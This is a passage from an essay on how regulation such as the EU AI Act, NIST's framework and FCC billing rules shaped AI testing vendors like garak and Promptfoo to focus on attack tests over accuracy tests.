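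Preparing for regulation should have led vendors to build accuracy tests as well as attack tests. The Commission's 2021 proposal put accuracy and cybersecurity in the same article, and NIST's first framework called for evidence that a system was valid and reliable. Both documents came before garak, so vendors might have built attack tests in anticipation of regulation, and Promptfoo offered tests for the AI Act's high-risk requirements before they applied. But vendors who prepared for both documents still gave most of their attention to security.

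Disclosure rules, by contrast, came before the tests. The FCC issued its first truth-in-billing order in 1999, and Promptfoo's *Release Notes* date the telecoms plugins to January 2026. The FCC can't have copied the rule from the software, and Promptfoo names the rule as the reason for the test. The 27-year gap also shows that the rule alone wasn't enough to prompt a test, since phone companies first had to start using chatbots that could misquote a bill.

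Regulation is therefore more likely to have reinforced the focus on attacks than to have started it, though its effect could still be substantial. A company that buys red-teaming software to use the Texas defence gives vendors another reason to improve their attack tests, and each new framework that refers to OWASP makes its ranking harder to ignore. The European standards for high-risk systems could have the opposite effect if they specify how to measure accuracy as precisely as security lists describe attacks.
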